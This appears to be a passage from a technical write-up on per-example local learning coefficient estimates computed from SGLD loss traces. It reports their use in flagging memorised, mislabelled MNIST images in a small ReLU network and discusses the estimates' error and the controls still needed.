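One run gives the covariance for every pair of examples whose losses the sampler records. These covariances are harder to estimate precisely than an average loss, because many of the correlations may be small. With 800 independent samples, random error alone would give two unrelated examples a correlation of about 0.035 in either direction. Successive SGLD samples resemble each other, so the actual error is larger.

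### Estimates for single inputs

The post *Interpreting Complexity* uses the recorded losses more directly. It keeps the original sampler but computes a separate estimate for each input:

λ̂_i = nβ (E[ℓ_i(w)] − ℓ_i(w*)).

The average of λ̂_i over the whole training set is the ordinary LLC estimate. But an individual λ̂_i doesn't approximate a true LLC, because w* need not minimise the loss on that input. In a quadratic basin, exact sampling gives

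λ̂_i = ½ tr(H_i (H + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹),

where H_i is the Hessian of the loss on that input. An input gets a high value if its loss curves sharply in directions where the average loss is comparatively flat.

This suggests a test for memorisation. If a network has memorised one unusual example, some changes to the weights should ruin its prediction for that example while hardly affecting the others. The post tests this with a two-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST with 10 percent of the training images deliberately mislabelled. The network learned the wrong labels and still classified ordinary test images almost perfectly. The mislabelled images had significantly higher estimates than the rest.

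In a network trained on the correct labels, the images with the highest estimates were mostly misshapen or ambiguous digits, and those with the lowest were generic. The estimates did not correlate with the initial loss, so they don't just measure how well the network does on each image. They could still reflect ordinary sensitivity to changes in the weights. Adding Gaussian noise of equal size to every weight would show whether the tempered local posterior is needed to find these images.

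The post also records a trace of the loss on each input over 1,000 sampling steps. The correlation between two inputs' traces is the negative of their normalised influence. A linear model trained on the traces identified mislabelled images with an accuracy above 0.95. If 10 percent of the images in that test had wrong labels, classifying every image as correctly labelled would give an accuracy of 0.90. The precision of 0.96 is more convincing, because it means that nearly all the images the model flagged were mislabelled.

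In another test, the traces of mislabelled training images formed a separate cluster from those of ordinary test images. The network had trained on the first group but not the second, so the clusters could reflect either memorisation of wrong labels or which images the network had seen. Adding correctly labelled training images would distinguish these explanations.
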